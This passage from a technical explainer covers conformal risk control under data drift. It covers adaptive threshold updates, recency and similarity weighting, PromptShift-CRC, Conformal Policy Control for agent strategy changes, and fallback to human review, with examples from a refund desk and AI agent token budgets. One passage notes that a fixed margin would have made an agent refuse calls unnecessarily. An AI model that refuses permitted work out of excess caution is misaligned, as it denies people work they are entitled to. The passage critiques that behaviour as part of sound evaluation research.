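where the last budget is the one after case T. The budget can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, the desk keeps both decisions and cannot miss, so the budget rises again. If it exceeds 1, every set is empty, every case is a miss and the budget falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average error differs from α by at most

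(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

This argument requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if the cases drift, change abruptly or come from an adversary. For α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 91/T, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 0.9 points after 10,000.

A larger step size tightens the bound and speeds up the reaction to a change, but it also makes the threshold less steady. Even if nothing changes and the calibration set is large, coverage with γ = 0.01 varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, the same standard deviation as coverage from a single new calibration set of 200 cases. With γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is nearly five points.

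The bound does not guarantee a miss rate for any particular day. Over any stretch of K labels, the miss rate equals α plus 1/(Kγ) times the fall in the working budget. With α = 10%, γ = 0.01 and 100 labels a day, Kγ is 1, so a day's miss rate is 10% plus the budget's fall that day. Three days of easy claims without a miss would raise the budget from 0.10 to 0.40. If hard claims then arrived, the next day's miss rate among the labelled claims could reach about 50% without violating the long-run bound.

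The method also needs prompt and complete labels. If fraud takes 90 days to surface, today's update responds to fraud from three months ago. If the claims desk learns of only half its misses, the updates push the observed miss rate towards 10% and the true rate towards 20%. The desk can avoid the second problem by auditing and labelling a random sample of claims and updating only on those.

Besanson tested the method in a setting where every label is available immediately. The system forecasts how many tokens an AI agent's next model call will use, adds a conformal margin, and allows the call only if the total fits the remaining budget. Coverage is the share of calls whose actual use stays within that total. Besanson calibrated the margin on replies from short conversations with ChatGPT and applied it to 29,314 replies from long ones. The test used recorded text and did not call a model.

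With a 90% target, the fixed margin gave 98.8% coverage and the adaptive margin, with γ = 0.02, gave 90.0%. The fixed margin was too cautious, and a system using it would have refused calls unnecessarily. Recalibration can therefore matter even when a change raises coverage. But the adaptive margin's 90.0% is weak evidence that it performed well at any particular time, because the long-run bound alone guarantees that average coverage over that many cases is within about 0.2 points of the target.

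### Giving more weight to recent or similar cases

An operator can also keep the old cases and give more weight to those most like the next one. The second section described Barber and colleagues' method for coverage, which tolerates any change in the data but loses coverage in proportion to a weighted total variation distance. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to other losses that never rise as the threshold rises. If the loss lies between A and B, and case i has weight wᵢ, they choose the smallest λ for which

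(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most

α + (B − A) Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where the sum is the same weighted distance as in Barber and colleagues' bound. The added term is the residual error, which an operator again usually cannot calculate.

Giving every old case a weight of zero would remove the residual but leave no data for setting a threshold. Farinhas and colleagues therefore balance the residual against a penalty for concentrating the weight on few cases. If the distance grows steadily with age, the best compromise is a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in time.

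One test used a factor of 0.99 on artificial data in which each case could have up to ten correct labels. The loss was the share of correct labels left out, and its limit was 0.20.

| Data | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two abrupt changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The weights brought the average loss back under the limit in both kinds of change. Part of the improvement comes from extra caution, since the loss also fell when the data did not change. Weights that fade this quickly have a small total, so the worst-case loss B assigned to the unseen case counts for more.

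In a question-answering test, Farinhas and colleagues gave more weight to calibration questions whose text resembled the new question. The loss stayed at 0.30, the same as with equal weights, but the average set shrank from 24.6 answers to 23.0. They split the questions at random, so the test had no distribution shift for the weighting to correct.

### Combining similarity weights with the adaptive update

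PromptShift-CRC is Opoku and Banahene's method for streams of prompts. It weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one, relies more on the most recent prompts when none are similar, and adjusts the working budget after each label.

For a fixed budget, and if scores are independent given the prompts, they prove that the miss probability is at most

α + 2 Σₛ pₛ · d_TV(Lₛ, Lₜ),

where pₛ is the weight of past prompt s, and Lₛ and Lₜ are the score distributions for that prompt and the current one. An operator can measure how similar two prompts are. Turning this into a limit on the residual requires knowing how fast the score distribution changes as prompts become less similar, which the method does not estimate.

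The long-run bound for the adaptive update holds for any weights, so long-run coverage is not a test of whether the weights help. Opoku and Banahene therefore also measured misses shortly after each change. The table gives averages over five kinds of artificial stream, each run 30 times with a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Coverage | Misses in the 150 cases after a change | Misses in the worst 120-case stretch |
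|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recent cases, no adaptive update | 85.4% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC, no adaptive update | 87.9% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| Short window of recent cases, adaptive update | 90.1% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, runs many step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have been working well. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the adaptive update. With that update, similarity weighting and a short window of recent cases produced almost the same number of misses. The best method's average coverage was above target, but it still missed 15.8% of cases in its worst stretch.

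Real model outputs gave similar results. Opoku and Banahene had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue 4,000 prompts, and used a classifier to score the toxicity of each continuation. They then presented the prompts in blocks, grouped by the toxicity of the prompts. In the period after each block change, 14.4% of continuations exceeded a fixed threshold, compared with 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC and 9.3% for the adaptive update with a long window.

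Across these experiments, similarity weighting reduced misses after a change by at most about half a percentage point compared with windows of recent cases at equally tight thresholds. Opoku and Banahene explain that their similarity measure groups prompts by topic, and that topic reveals little about risk. For a prompt from the most toxic block, the measure gave other prompts from that block only 1.03 times the weight of the rest. Making the measure more selective produced no consistent gain.

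The practical advantage of PromptShift-CRC is that nobody has to choose a window length. The shortest window worked best on the artificial streams and the longest worked best on the toxicity data. PromptShift-CRC avoided the worst window in both cases. But it does not make the model more useful. On academic questions that a small model often got wrong, every method reached the coverage target, but the thresholds were so high that the system flagged at least 99.9% of questions for intervention.

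### When the system causes the shift

Some systems change their own future cases. An agent that starts offering store credit instead of refunds will see different outcomes from those in its log. *Conformal Policy Control* addresses this problem. It uses "policy" to mean an agent's strategy, defined as the probabilities with which it chooses actions in each situation. The operator has an old strategy π₀ with acceptable risk and a new strategy π₁ that is expected to give better results. The method finds how far the agent can move towards the new strategy while keeping the expected loss near a limit α.

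Weighting old cases is easier here than after a change in customers. The operator knows the probability of each action under both strategies, so it does not have to estimate their ratio. The method caps that ratio at a number β and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(action) ∝ min(π₁(action), β · π₀(action)).

Suppose that for one kind of claim the old strategy offers a refund 70% of the time, a replacement 25% and store credit 5%. The new strategy offers them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. With β = 2, the three terms are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, which become 40%, 40% and 20% after rescaling. Store credit is then four times as common as under the old strategy, instead of twelve times. To get these rates, the agent can draw an action from the new strategy and always carry it out if it is a refund or replacement. If it is store credit, the agent carries it out one time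 in six and otherwise draws again.

To choose β, the operator starts with a value that keeps the new strategy close to the old one, then tries larger values in order. At each value, the operator estimates the risk by weighting the logged losses by how much more or less likely the capped strategy is than the old one to choose the same actions, and adding a term that assumes the worst possible loss on the next case. The operator stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. This avoids the bias that comes from estimating the risk of every value and picking the largest one that looks safe.

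If the losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss under the chosen strategy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in β when one case is replaced. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%, so even this guarantee has a residual.

In one experiment, a small language model had to improve token sequences in an artificial task resembling protein design. Without control of the violation rate, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon violated the task's constraints. The control method could hold violations to the chosen level while the results still improved. Moderate limits on the violation rate, above 60%, slightly outperformed no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A refund desk would need a far stricter limit, and the experiment does not show how much improvement would remain under one.

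The guarantee assumes that the situations facing the agent and the way outcomes depend on its actions stay the same. It therefore does not cover fraudsters who adapt to the new strategy. Every action must also have some probability under the old strategy. If the old desk never offered store credit, its log contains no store credit outcomes to weight. The exact weights in the proof require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

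### What to do until the new threshold is ready

When the shop makes the change itself, it can limit the damage from an undetected mistake by releasing the new version in stages. Suppose the new version decides a random 5% of the 10,000 daily claims and misses 15% instead of 10%. The shop still needs about 250 labels to notice. If it audits 100 of the new version's 500 claims each day, it will have enough labels after two and a half days. In that time the new version will cause about 63 extra misses, compared with 1,250 under a full release.

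A staged release also shows some customer reactions that a silent run cannot. But fraudsters may react less when only 5% of claims reach the new version, and the results apply to all customers only if the shop picks that 5% at random. Staging does not protect against outside changes, because they affect every claim at once.

A more cautious threshold protects against both kinds of change only if the scores still separate easy cases from hard ones. At the refund desk, raising the threshold is cautious only if it is already above 0.50. Below that, a higher threshold can turn empty sets into automated decisions, as shown in the section on changed instructions. If a new policy reverses decisions that the model scores at 0.03 and 0.97, even a threshold of 0.95 leaves all of those errors in place.

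Saeed and colleagues' system falls back to the stricter of two thresholds after an alarm or when an input looks unfamiliar. One threshold is certified on ordinary cases and the other on data chosen to represent a shift. No guarantee applies to other shifts, so they counted how often the error rate among answered cases exceeded the 10% target. It did so in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their learned risk score, in 5 to 15 with the model's highest probability as the score, and in 9 to 14 when the system answered only if a conformal prediction set contained a single option. Choosing the threshold by how unfamiliar an input looked changed little. Most of the benefit came from a better risk score and from including shifted data in the calibration.

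Sending claims to people is the only interim measure that does not depend on the model's scores, but it takes the most staff time. If the desk automates half of its 10,000 daily claims and a person needs five minutes for each, suspending automation adds more than 400 hours of work a day. The shop can reduce this by suspending automation only for the affected group, if it can identify one. For the shorter return window, that group is the 9% of claims that arrive between day 15 and day 30, or about 900 a day.

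Those reviews can also supply the labels for a new threshold. If staff decide all 900 claims without seeing the model's scores, the shop has enough labels for the affected group within a day. It can then compute a separate threshold for the group and resume automation there. Reviewing only the claims the model is unsure about would work less well, because the calibration set would leave out the confident mistakes that the new threshold has to catch.
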